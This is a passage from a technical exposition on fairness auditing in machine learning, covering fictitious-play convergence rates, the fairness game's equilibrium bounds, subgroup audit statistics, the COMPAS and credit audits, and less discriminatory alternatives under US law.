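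Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) for zero-sum games of any size. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. They showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) on an n-by-n table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Their example depends on breaking ties between equally good moves in the way that slows convergence most. In 2021, Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono proved that Karlin's rate holds on the same table with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

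That left open whether fictitious play could be slow without unfavorable tie-breaking. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, July 2025) shows that it can, using a game with ten moves per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed it up.

In Wang's game, nine of the ten moves form three linked copies of rock, paper, scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting scores. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, moves to the next and eventually comes back. In plain rock, paper, scissors, the best move's cumulative score after t rounds is about √t, and dividing by t gives a gap of about t^(−1/2). In Wang's game, the links between the copies undo the progress made in each, so every stretch of about t^(2/3) rounds adds about t^(1/3) to the best score, as if the copy had started afresh. About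 t^(1/3) such stretches fit into t rounds, so the score grows to about t^(2/3), and dividing by t gives a gap of about t^(−1/3).

In autumn 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no limit to this slowing. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). They also found a seven-move game in which the gap shrinks at Wang's rate.

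| Moves per player | Gap shrinks as | Factor by which rounds must grow to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 |

The construction starts from rock, paper, scissors and repeatedly adds 2k + 3 moves, leaving the existing game intact each time. One of the new moves becomes the best response when a long stretch of the old game ends, and the others restore the scores so that another, longer stretch can begin. After a prescribed first move, every best response is unique. The construction implies that no fixed power of t, however small, bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. The researchers developed it with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

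Kearns and colleagues knew they were giving up a guarantee when they chose fictitious play in 2018. They described it as "conjectured to converge quickly", and at the time only the version of Karlin's conjecture with worst-case tie-breaking had been disproved. The conjecture is now known not to hold for all zero-sum games.

The slow games are artificial, though. Both players have the same list of moves, and the payoffs are tuned so that each stretch of play undoes the last. A learner choosing classifiers and an auditor choosing subgroups have different moves, and neither Wang nor Abernethy and colleagues construct a slow fairness game. On real data, fictitious play usually settled within several thousand rounds. But Abernethy and colleagues leave open the question of which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate, so a developer can't count on fast convergence and has to measure the gap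 as the game proceeds.

Changing the step size may help. After t rounds, fictitious play gives the newest move a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight that makes the gap as small as possible, subject to a small minimum. Without the minimum, the best weight is sometimes zero and the method gets stuck, as it does in rock, paper, scissors when the players break ties in a fixed order. They prove that the gap shrinks as 1/T, with a constant that depends on the game, and in their experiments on random games the method was faster than ordinary fictitious play. In a fairness game, each round would take more computation, because trying out a weight means computing the gap at the new averages, which takes a training run for the learner and a search for the auditor.

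### When to stop

The stopping test of Agarwal and colleagues works for any of these procedures. Take the average pair (D̄, λ̄) and compute three payoffs:

- the payoff of the pair itself
- the highest payoff the auditor could reach against D̄, by playing its best response
- the lowest loss the learner could reach against λ̄, by training one more classifier

For a given pair of strategies, the auditor's possible gain is the highest payoff it could get against the learner's strategy minus the pair's payoff. The learner's possible gain is the pair's payoff minus the lowest loss it could get against the auditor's strategy. If both gains are at most ν, the pair is by definition an approximate equilibrium, and the program can stop.

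In fictitious play, the test needs no extra training runs because the players' next moves are already best responses to the averages. With ν = 0.05, the four-cell game first passes after 14 moves. By then, the learner has copied in 2 of them and the auditor has penalized in 9. The pair's payoff is 0.383. The learner could lower it to 0.339 and the auditor could raise it to 0.429, so their gains are 0.043 and 0.046, both below ν.

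At t = 10, the learner's mixture is exactly the best fair classifier, but the test fails because it requires good averages from both players. The auditor's record puts so much weight on penalties that a constant classifier has a loss of only 0.275 against it, while the pair's payoff is 0.4. The gap can also rise again, as it does between 23 and 30 moves, so a program that runs for a fixed number of rounds should keep the pair with the smallest gap.

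The test doesn't depend on how the players arrived at the pair. Fictitious play has no speed guarantee and may take the developer longer, but a pair that passes is as good as one from a procedure with a proven rate.

The test depends on exact oracles. If the learner's training run misses a better classifier, the lowest loss found is too high, and if the auditor's search misses a worse subgroup, the highest payoff found is too low. Both errors make the gains look smaller than they are.

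In the four-cell game, an auditor that relies on a regression on race and sex finds no violation in the copying classifier, so it takes no action. The learner's best reply to no action is to copy, with a loss of 0. All three payoffs are then 0, so the game passes the test on the first move, even though the classifier rejects every black woman.

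## What an approximate equilibrium proves

Once the stopping test passes, the developer has a mixed classifier D̂ and an average set of multipliers λ̂ from which neither player can gain more than ν by switching. Kearns and colleagues prove that any such pair satisfies two bounds:

error of D̂ ≤ OPT + 2ν

violation of D̂ on every subgroup in G ≤ γ + (1 + 2ν) / C

The first bound means that D̂ is almost as accurate as the best fair mixture. The second means that its unfairness can exceed the tolerance only by an amount that shrinks as the cap C grows. Agarwal and colleagues prove the same bounds for a short list of groups.

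### The proof

Let D* be the best fair mixture, whose error is OPT. Let E be the amount by which D̂'s worst subgroup violation exceeds γ, or zero if it doesn't.

1. The auditor could switch to its best response, which puts the whole budget C on the worst constraint if D̂ breaks one and charges nothing otherwise. The payoff would be err(D̂) + C × E. The auditor can gain at most ν, so L(D̂, λ̂) ≥ err(D̂) + C × E − ν.
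2. The learner could switch to D*, and it too can gain at most ν, so L(D̂, λ̂) ≤ L(D*, λ̂) + ν.
3. D* breaks no constraint, so its signed violations are all zero or negative. Multipliers are never negative, so they can only lower its loss, and L(D*, λ̂) ≤ OPT.
4. Together these give err(D̂) + C × E ≤ OPT + 2ν.

Both bounds follow from the last line. C × E is never negative, so err(D̂) ≤ OPT + 2ν. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so C × E is at most 1 + 2ν, and dividing by C gives the fairness bound.

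### A lower bound on the error of every fair mixture

D̂ is an example of what the class can do. Anyone can measure its error and its violations, but no example can show that the class contains nothing better. That takes an argument about every mixture at once, and the multipliers supply it. For any multipliers λ and any mixture D within the tolerance,

lowest loss of any classifier in H against λ ≤ L(D, λ) ≤ err(D)

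The first inequality holds because a mixture's loss is an average of its members' losses. The second is step 3 of the proof, applied to D instead of D*. The lowest loss against λ is therefore a lower bound on OPT. This bound holds without an equilibrium or a cap, so a developer could get one by guessing the multipliers and running the training program once.

In the four-cell example, with H containing the copying classifier and the two constant ones, a price on over-acceptance of black men gives these bounds:

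| Price | Loss of copying | Loss of a constant classifier | Lower bound on the error of every fair mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a multiplier of 3, no mixture within the tolerance can err on fewer than 30% of people. With a multiplier of 4, the bound is 40%, and the mixture that copies 20% of the time has exactly that error rate, so OPT is 0.4. Above 4 the bound still holds but weakens, because the constant classifiers get a larger deduction for their unused tolerance.

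The bound also covers single classifiers, because each is a mixture with all its probability on one member, but it may be loose for them. Here, the best single classifier within the tolerance misclassifies 50% of people, not 40%.

Enlarging H can make a bound useless. With all 16 labellings of the four groups, a multiplier of 4 on black men alone proves only that errors exceed −10%, and the developer needs a multiplier of 1 on each intersection to get back to 0.4. Such well-spread multipliers would be hard to guess in a real problem, which is why the game is useful. Near an equilibrium, the multipliers give a good bound. The auditor could always have taken no action, so L(D̂, λ̂) is at least err(D̂) − ν. The learner can lower this loss by at most ν, so the lowest loss against λ̂ is at least err(D̂) − 2ν.

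### Trapping the best fair error

If D̂ is within the tolerance γ, its error is an upper bound on OPT. If D̂ exceeds the tolerance by E, the developer can mix in a constant classifier, which has no gaps. Using the constant classifier with probability E / (γ + E) reduces the worst violation to exactly γ, so the error of the resulting mixture is an upper bound on OPT.

After 30 moves of fictitious play in the four-cell game, the learner has copied 30% of the time. The violation is 0.0375, so E is 0.0125 and the repair uses a constant classifier one third of the time. The repaired mixture copies 20% of the time and has an error of 0.4. The average multiplier is 4, which gives a lower bound of 0.4. The error matches this bound, so OPT is 0.4, even though the gap between the players' best payoffs is still 0.075.

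The upper and lower bounds on OPT need not come from the same round. The learner's mixture is already the best fair one after 10 moves, but the multipliers do not give the lower bound that proves this until move 30. A program that keeps the highest lower bound and the best fair mixture found so far will often determine OPT well before any single pair passes the test.

### The fairness bound at C = 10

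The bound on violations depends on the cap, which Kearns and colleagues set to 10 in their published experiments. The slack, (1 + 2ν) / C, is then at least 0.1 however long the game runs. On their data about US communities, the least fair classifier on the trade-off curve they report has a violation of 0.025 and an error of about 0.12. Even at a tolerance of zero, the theorem would not rule that classifier out. No classifier on that data could have a violation above 0.175, which is a quarter of the share of communities with negative labels (70%).

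The bound is just as weak in the four-cell example. With γ = 0.025 and C = 10, it is at least 0.125, which is the violation of the gerrymandered classifier.

Raising the cap increases the bounds on the number of rounds. A slack of 0.005 requires a cap of at least 200. At that cap, exponentiated gradient's bound would be 400 times larger than at C = 10, and the bound for follow the perturbed leader would rise from 105 million rounds at a cap of 20 to about a trillion.

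The proof gives a somewhat tighter bound if we replace the 1 in the slack with OPT − err(D̂), which is usually much smaller. On the communities data, a constant classifier errs on 30% of communities, so OPT is at most 0.30. If D̂ has an error of 0.12, its excess violation is at most (0.30 − 0.12 + 2ν) / 10, or 0.018 + 0.2ν. That is still nearly as large as the 0.025 in question.

The slack nearly disappears if the cap is known to exceed T, the sum of the multipliers at the equilibrium of the game without a cap. T limits how much accuracy a mixture can buy by breaking the tolerance, since a mixture that exceeds it by E has an error of at least OPT − T × E. Putting this into the last line of the proof gives

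E ≤ 2ν / (C − T)

In the four-cell game T is 4, so with C = 10 and ν = 0.05 the excess is at most 0.017, while the theorem's bound is 0.11. On real data, a lower bound on OPT gives an upper bound on T, because T is at most (the constant classifier's error − OPT) / γ. Suppose a constant classifier errs on 30% of people, γ is 0.02, and some multipliers give a lower bound of 0.15 on OPT. Then T is at most (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.02 = 7.5, and a cap of C = 10 keeps the excess to at most 0.8ν.

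This is probably why a cap of 10 seemed enough for Kearns and colleagues. On their trade-off curve, error falls from about 0.21 at zero violation to about 0.12 at a violation of 0.025, an average drop of 3.6 units of error per unit of violation. The curve may be much steeper near zero, though, so a cap of 10 could be too low for a very small tolerance.

The simplest remedy is for the developer to audit the final mixture directly, by running the auditor's search on D̂ once and reporting the worst violation it finds. The stopping test already does this search to compute the auditor's highest payoff, so the measurement requires no extra computation, and it replaces the theorem's second bound.

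### When an oracle misses something

Everything so far assumes that the auditor's search finds the worst subgroup and that the learner's training finds the best classifier. In practice both are heuristics, and a failure of each undermines a different claim.

| Claim | Auditor's search misses subgroups | Learner's training misses classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The worst violation of D̂ is the one measured | May be false | Still true |
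| No fair mixture over H has an error below the computed bound | Still true, perhaps loose | May be false |
| The error of D̂ is at most OPT + 2ν | Still true | May be false |

The proof of the error bound uses only the auditor's option to take no action, which requires no search. The lower bound on error holds for any multipliers, even those on badly chosen subgroups. The only harm a weak auditor does is therefore to miss violations. In the four-cell game, an auditor that relies on regression misses the copying classifier's violation of 0.125, and the resulting lower bound on error is 0, which is valid but uninformative.

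With a weak learner, by contrast, the mixture can be fair while the claim about the class is wrong. Suppose H consists of all decision trees of depth two on race and sex, which can produce all 16 labellings. Training programs usually grow trees one split at a time. In the four-cell population neither race nor sex alone predicts the label, so no first split reduces the error, and a program that requires each split to reduce the error returns a constant classifier. The auditor finds no gap, and the test passes on the first move with all payoffs at 0.5. The developer then concludes that no fair mixture of these trees errs on fewer than 50% of people, when the best one errs on 40%.

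If the developer can show that training always comes within some β of the lowest loss, subtracting β from the computed bound makes it valid again, and the error bound becomes OPT + 2ν + β. Nobody has such a β for the pair of linear regressions that Kearns and colleagues use as their learner. Their runs show what mixtures of linear rules can achieve on the data, but don't rule out that other such mixtures do better. A mixed-integer solver could supply a β for small problems, because it bounds the lowest loss even when it stops early.

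### From the sample to the population

OPT, the violations and the multipliers all refer to a data set, and the classifier will decide about people who aren't in it. Kearns and colleagues bound the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in H and every subgroup in G at once, the violation on a sample of m people differs from the violation in the population by at most a constant times

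√( [ (VC(H) + VC(G)) × log m + log(1/δ) ] / m )

up to further logarithmic factors, where VC(H) and VC(G) are the VC dimensions of the two classes. Both appear because a violation depends on who is accepted and in the subgroup at the same time. On m people, the number of different sets of accepted members is at most the number of labelings from H times the number from G, and by Sauer's lemma that product is at most about m^(VC(H) + VC(G)). The bound extends to mixtures without any penalty for the number of classifiers in them, since a mixture's signed violation is an average of its members' signed violations.

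The bound is uninformative for the communities data. The learner's linear rules over 122 features have a VC dimension of 123, and the auditor's rules over 18 attributes have a VC dimension of 19. With 1,994 communities and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives about 0.74, but no violation can exceed 0.175. An accuracy of 0.01 would require about 24 million communities. Kearns and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the 1,994 communities as the whole population, so their published trade-offs describe the training data.

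Fresh data make the problem much easier, because once the mixture is fixed, H no longer matters and the auditor only has to be right about every subgroup in G for one classifier. Suppose G contains a million conjunctions and the auditor has data on 20,000 people that was not used in training. If the overall acceptance rate is known, then by Hoeffding's inequality all million measured violations are within 0.021 of their population values with probability 95%. The margin for one subgroup chosen beforehand is 0.010, so covering a million subgroups only about doubles it.

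The lower bound on OPT needs a different correction, because the best fair mixture in the population may slightly exceed the tolerance on the sample, and a bound computed at γ would then not apply to it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore loosen each constraint on the sample by its sampling error. In the four-cell example, the best fair error is 0.5 − 4γ. If sampling error is at most 0.01 throughout, the developer plays the game at a tolerance of 0.035, gets a bound of 0.36, and subtracts another 0.01 for sampling error in the error rate itself. The developer can then claim that no fair mixture errs on fewer than 35% of people in the population.

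The lower bound also holds however rich H is. The best fair mixture in the population is the same whatever sample the developer draws, so the sampling error has to be small only for that mixture, across the subgroups in G. A very rich H does make the bound low, because it can fit the sample almost perfectly, which reduces the learner's lowest loss.

The developer can also use sampling error to decide when to stop the game. Agarwal and colleagues suggest shrinking ν in proportion to 1/√n and raising the cap in proportion to √n, where n is the number of training examples. Once play reaches that ν, more rounds reduce an error that is already smaller than the sampling error. Even with this stopping rule, their bound on the number of rounds grows with n².

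### Confidence statements about small subgroups

Because violations are weighted by subgroup share, a margin of 0.021 places no limit on the gap in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population. The margins that Agarwal and colleagues prove for raw gaps grow as the group shrinks, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its size. To draw conclusions about each subgroup, an auditor needs intervals that adapt to its size and hold for all subgroups at once.

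Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct such intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. They need only the model's predictions on held-out data. On every resample they find the largest estimation error over all subgroups, after multiplying each error by the square of the subgroup's share to keep tiny groups from dominating. If t is the value that this maximum exceeds on only 5% of resamples, then

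true gap in g ≥ measured gap in g − t / share(g)²

holds for every subgroup together with a probability that approaches 95% as the data grow, provided that G has a finite VC dimension. A similar formula gives upper bounds.

Dividing by the squared share makes the margin 100 times t for a 10% subgroup and 10,000 times t for a 1% subgroup. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the errors so that, above a minimum subgroup size, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. In a simulation with 400 held-out points, the method with rescaling certified 43% of the subgroups whose true error was below the threshold, compared with 15% without it. The guarantee is only approximate on small samples. Intervals designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81% to 87% of trials with 200 points and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

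Finding the largest error on each resample requires a search over G, which is the same computational problem the auditor faces, and the rescaled version requires checking the subgroups one by one. A heuristic that misses the maximum would make t too small and the intervals too narrow.

Cherian and Candès hold accusations to a looser standard than certificates, because wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly clearing one. They limit the expected fraction of flags that are false. They set this limit at 10% when they audited COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, on 6,781 people. They looked for intersections of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25. Among black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young.

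Some groups are too small for any method to flag. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a subgroup's acceptance rate differs from everyone else's. It uses the normal approximation when there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian simulation otherwise. If a classifier rejects half the population, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test detects a disadvantage at the 5% level. If it rejects 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. A rough calculation explains this minimum, since 35 people picked at random would all be rejected with probability 0.9^35, about 2.5%.

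A test that finds nothing in a small group doesn't show that the group is treated fairly. To certify that a gap is below 5 points, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 5 points. For a group with an acceptance rate near 50%, the usual 95% interval is about 10 points either way with 100 members, and it takes about 384 members to narrow it to 5 points either way. Most fine intersections have too little data to tell whether the group is treated fairly.

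*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes a problem with building the significance test into training so that the learner is penalized only for disparities the data support. If the penalty is the gap divided by its estimated standard error, training can reduce the penalty by making the estimate noisier, without shrinking the gap. The paper's method therefore treats the threshold as a constant within each training step and leaves certification to a separate audit on held-out data.

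### What the proof takes as given

The lower bound applies only to mixtures over H. If H is the set of linear rules over 122 features, a bound of 0.15 doesn't rule out a boosted ensemble of trees with an error of 0.10 and the same violations. Sometimes the data impose the limit, whatever H is. In the four-cell example, the labels within each group are uniform, so a classifier's error depends only on the four acceptance rates, and at a tolerance of 0.025 no classifier can have an error below 40%. A developer can't tell from the multipliers alone whether the limit comes from H or from the data.

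These conclusions also depend on G and the fairness measure. Limiting G to men, women, black people and white people lowered the best fair error in the example from 0.4 to 0. Changing the measure from acceptance rates to false positive rates also lowers it to 0, even with all four intersections in G. The copying classifier makes no mistakes, so its false positive rate is zero in every subgroup. It is therefore perfectly fair by that measure, even though it rejects every black woman.

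This choice also matters in real disputes. Cherian and Candès examined both the false positive disparities in COMPAS and how often defendants whom the tool rated high-risk went on to reoffend. With 90% confidence, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. A high-risk score was no less reliable for black defendants, as the tool's makers had argued, but the tool also wrongly labelled young black defendants high-risk unusually often.

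Finally, the proof covers only the data supplied, including the labels that define an error. If past decisions or police records distorted those labels, OPT is measured against the distorted labels. The party under audit may also choose which records to hand over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that this party can select a sample that looks fair and representative even when the full data are unfair and the sample misrepresents them, so checking the sample requires access to the full data.

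## Checking whether a fairer model exists in the class

An outside auditor usually starts from a model already in use and wants to know whether its owner could have chosen a fairer one. To find out, the auditor has to compare the model with alternatives in H that are about as accurate. Without that restriction, a search for the smallest violation could return a constant classifier, which has no violation at all, and a lender could fairly reply that accepting everyone would bankrupt it.

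### Minimizing disparity at a fixed loss

The game so far minimized error subject to a limit on unfairness. The auditor's problem swaps the two:

minimize disparity(D) over all mixed classifiers D

subject to loss(D) ≤ ε

In the four-cell example, the best fair error is 0.5 − 4γ, so the smallest violation that a mixture with error ε can have is (0.5 − ε)/4. Suppose a lender buys a model that errs on 20% of people and has a violation of 0.10. Some mixture over H has the same error and a violation of 0.075, so a fairer model exists.

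Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, turn this check into an audit. Their set of good models contains every model whose loss is at most ε. The benchmark is the model in use, and ε is typically its loss plus a small percentage. The idea goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed in 2001 that many models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, and named this the Rashomon effect. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender may not know what gap in credit scores is acceptable but can easily name an acceptable default rate. The auditor needs only the benchmark's average loss, so the benchmark can stay secret.

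They measure disparity as the difference between two groups' average predictions, either over everyone or only over people with a particular true outcome. Minimizing and then maximizing it over the set of good models gives a range, and the auditor can see where the benchmark falls. The Lagrangian has a single multiplier:

L(D, λ) = disparity(D) + λ × (loss(D) − ε)

The second player now sets only a penalty λ on inaccuracy, rather than picking a subgroup. Its best response is to set λ to zero if the mixture is within the loss limit and to the cap otherwise. The learner's best response is again cost-sensitive classification. A positive prediction for a member of one group adds to the disparity, one for a member of the other group subtracts from it, and each person's ordinary prediction loss is weighted by λ. For models that output scores, Coston and colleagues replace the score with yes/no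 decisions at a grid of cutoffs, so each person appears in the training data once per cutoff. They find the near-equilibrium with the exponentiated gradient algorithm.

In the four-cell example with ε = 0.2, the Lagrangian is 0.125 − 0.2λ for copying the label and 0.3λ for a constant classifier. The two are equal at λ = 0.25, where their shared value, 0.075, is the smallest violation achievable within the error limit. This multiplier is the reciprocal of the earlier one, 4, because it measures unfairness per unit of error. Allowing an extra 0.01 of error therefore lowers the smallest violation by 0.0025. As in the original game, any multiplier gives a lower bound, here on the violation of every mixture within the error limit.

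With one constraint, a linear program can shrink the final mixture to at most two models. If no model meets the loss limit, the procedure returns no solution.

Minimizing a signed difference can push it past zero and favor the other group. To find the smallest gap in either direction, Coston and colleagues minimize a number ξ subject to disparity ≤ ξ, −disparity ≤ ξ and the loss limit. These three constraints require three multipliers.

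### Consumer credit

Coston and colleagues used 7,414 personal loan applications that new customers made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. They looked for linear models that predict default with a smaller gap between applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions and other applicants. Applicants from those regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans.

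A bank learns whether a customer defaults only if it makes the loan, and only 44.9% of the applications led to a loan. Coston and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Their remedy assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded data, those who got loans and those who didn't would default at the same rate. They estimate default risk from the funded loans and use the estimates to replace either the missing outcomes or all outcomes.

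To check the results against known outcomes, the researchers generated artificial funding decisions and defaults from random forests fitted to a fifth of the applications. They based the loss limit on the training loss of the most accurate linear model. Both versions of the remedy reduced the gap between regions, and their models ranked applicants by risk about as well as the benchmarks did. When they evaluated the models only on funded applicants, every method looked fairer than it was. An auditor who used only the bank's repayment records would also overestimate the models' fairness.

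### The COMPAS audit

The second study concerns COMPAS, a recidivism score. Its maker uses up to 137 features, which are not public. Coston and colleagues used data that the news organization ProPublica collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their H contained logistic regressions on age, number of prior offenses, and the squares and product of the two. They counted a model as good if its training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. They trained on half of the data and measured the gap in average predictions between black and white defendants on the other half.

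| Defendants compared | Smallest gap among good models | Largest gap among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any good model on all three measures, though the strength of the evidence varies. Treating the estimates as independent, its gap exceeds the largest among the good models by about five standard errors for all defendants, three for those who did not reoffend, and only one and a half for those who did. The difference between COMPAS and the fairest good model is much larger on every measure.

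The audit shows that simple models on two features predict about as well as COMPAS with far smaller gaps, and Coston and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't justify the disparity. The audit doesn't show that COMPAS is the most unfair model possible, because COMPAS almost certainly lies outside H. If it belonged to H, it would be a good model and would fall within the range, sampling error aside.

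The minimum gaps in the last two rows are positive, so no model in this H that is about as accurate as COMPAS removes the gap among people with the same outcome. A model that uses other features might. The data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the researchers did not correct for this.

### From one pair of groups to a rich subgroup class

Both studies compare a single pair of groups. In the four-cell population, a search that compared only racial groups would return the gerrymandered copying classifier.

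The auditor would minimize the worst violation over all subgroups in G. The second player would choose subgroups, as in the original game, and also penalize loss. Equivalently, the auditor can play the original game at several values of the tolerance γ. The best fair error never rises as γ rises, so the auditor can search by repeatedly halving the range of γ. Because a violation of statistical parity can't exceed 0.25, ten games are enough to locate the smallest achievable γ to within about 0.0003.

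This approach requires searching G in every round, which is computationally hard and relies on unreliable heuristics. If the search misses a subgroup, the supposedly fairer alternative may treat that subgroup worse than the benchmark does. A rich G also makes it harder to find the upper end of the range. Finding the most unfair good model means choosing both the classifier and the subgroup to increase the violation, so the two players have the same aim and the minimax theorem does not help. The auditor would need a separate maximization for each subgroup and direction.

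### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

Under US disparate impact law, which applies to employment, lending and housing, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it harms a protected group disproportionately. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same need with less disparity and that the defendant could have found without undue hardship.

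Plaintiffs have raised this question against insurers too. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) cites a 2022 complaint over State Farm's claims processing, in which the plaintiffs asked whether a "substantially equally or more valid alternative" would reduce the discriminatory impact.

Coston and colleagues offer the set of good models as one way to formalize business necessity. The loss limit then represents a legal standard, which is vague. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously required alternatives to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or merely to serve the same purpose. "Equally effective" would allow no extra loss, and the US housing department rejected that standard in its 2013 rule and again in 2023. The 1% limit in the COMPAS study is one reading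 of "approximately", and no statute sets the number.

The size of the improvement matters too. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which six federal appeals courts endorsed asking whether an employment disparity is large enough to matter in practice, three opposed doing so and three had no clear precedent.

### Why measured performance can't define an alternative

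*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a useless rule can satisfy a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm. A court would probably measure accuracy on the firm's development data, since the true outcomes of later applicants arrive slowly or never. It could measure disparity on the deployment data, the people the model actually judged, because that requires only the decisions. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can accept exactly the people with positive labels in the development data and everyone in the deployment data. This rule has perfect accuracy on the first data set and zero disparity on the second.

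There is no sharp line between this rule and ordinary overfitting, since a flexible enough neural network can also fit its training data perfectly. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future data and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. When two models come from the same class, measurements on representative data are a reasonable guide to how they will compare on future data. When comparing a logistic regression with a complex neural network, a court has to judge which model's measured results are more likely to hold on future data.

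Laufer and colleagues also ask which data the comparison should use. A firm may have had two models that looked identical in development and picked one at random. If the other model later looks better on deployment data, a plaintiff can present it as the alternative, even though the firm could not have known this when it chose. They would use development data to decide whether the firm did wrong, and all the data to decide which model it should use from now on.

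Firms might object that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's utility as its true positive rate minus a weight times its false positive rate, and compute the utility above which the two goals conflict. Suppose the weight is 1 and two groups of 500 people have 300 and 200 qualified members. A perfect classifier has a utility of 1 and a 20-point gap between the groups' selection rates. Rejecting 100 qualified people from the first group closes the gap and lowers the utility to 0.8. Any model with a utility of 0.8 or less therefore has an equally useful alternative with no gap. For example, a model that accepts 85% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people has a utility of 0.75, so it has such an alternative.

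This alternative model may be impossible to build in practice, because the calculation lets it use the true labels. The result refutes the claim that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't give the plaintiff a usable model.

A firm might also argue that searching for a fairer rule is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any rule has a smaller gap at the same utility is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows the whole population. The problem is hard because the firm must either accept or reject all applicants of a given type, as in the puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Randomized rules avoid this difficulty because choosing acceptance probabilities is a linear program. Even for deterministic rules, an efficient algorithm can get as close to the smallest gap as desired. So if the law requires an alternative to be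 better by some minimum amount, NP-completeness is a weak defense.

### Testing whether an alternative exists

A candidate algorithm may look better on a sample by chance. Auerbach and colleagues test the hypothesis that no algorithm in a class the analyst specifies improves on the benchmark by a stated amount. An improvement means higher accuracy for each of two groups and a smaller gap between them.

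1. The analyst splits the data into two parts and uses the first to find a promising candidate by any method, which could include the fairness game.
2. On the second part, the analyst tests whether the candidate's gains in accuracy and fairness are statistically significant, using the bootstrap.
3. The analyst repeats both steps on new random splits and takes the median p-value. The test rejects the hypothesis if the median is below half the significance level.

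Taking the median of the p-values from different splits guards against an analyst who wants to find discrimination and keeps splitting the data until one split shows it. Auerbach and colleagues prove that combining the p-values makes a false rejection less likely than letting the analyst pick one.

They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enroll patients in an intensive care program. The test rejected the hypothesis, and large gains in fairness were possible without loss of accuracy. They could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without loss of fairness.

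Failing to reject is much weaker evidence, because the analyst may have searched badly. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, avoid searching for a candidate by considering every algorithm that uses the given features. Each algorithm has a pair of error rates, one for each group. Algorithms may randomize, so the achievable pairs form a convex set. A second convex set contains the pairs that are at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the benchmark. If a straight line can separate the two sets so that they touch only at the benchmark, no alternative exists. Liu and Molinari estimate the achievable set from the data and test whether such a line exists.

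In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend the approach to missing outcomes without assuming that people with and without recorded outcomes are alike. They fill in each missing outcome with the benchmark's own decision. An applicant the benchmark would reject counts as having defaulted, and one it would accept counts as having repaid. This is the most favorable assumption for the benchmark, because the benchmark then makes no errors on these people. If an alternative still beats the benchmark, they construct a single algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes really were.

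The method covers yes/no outcomes and measures fairness by acceptance rates. It also needs records of both outcomes for every type of applicant. A bank that has always rejected everyone below a cutoff lacks these records for those applicants, so the method is better suited to settings like bail, where judges with differing views release some defendants of nearly every type. Liu and colleagues were still developing the software and the first applications in October 2026.

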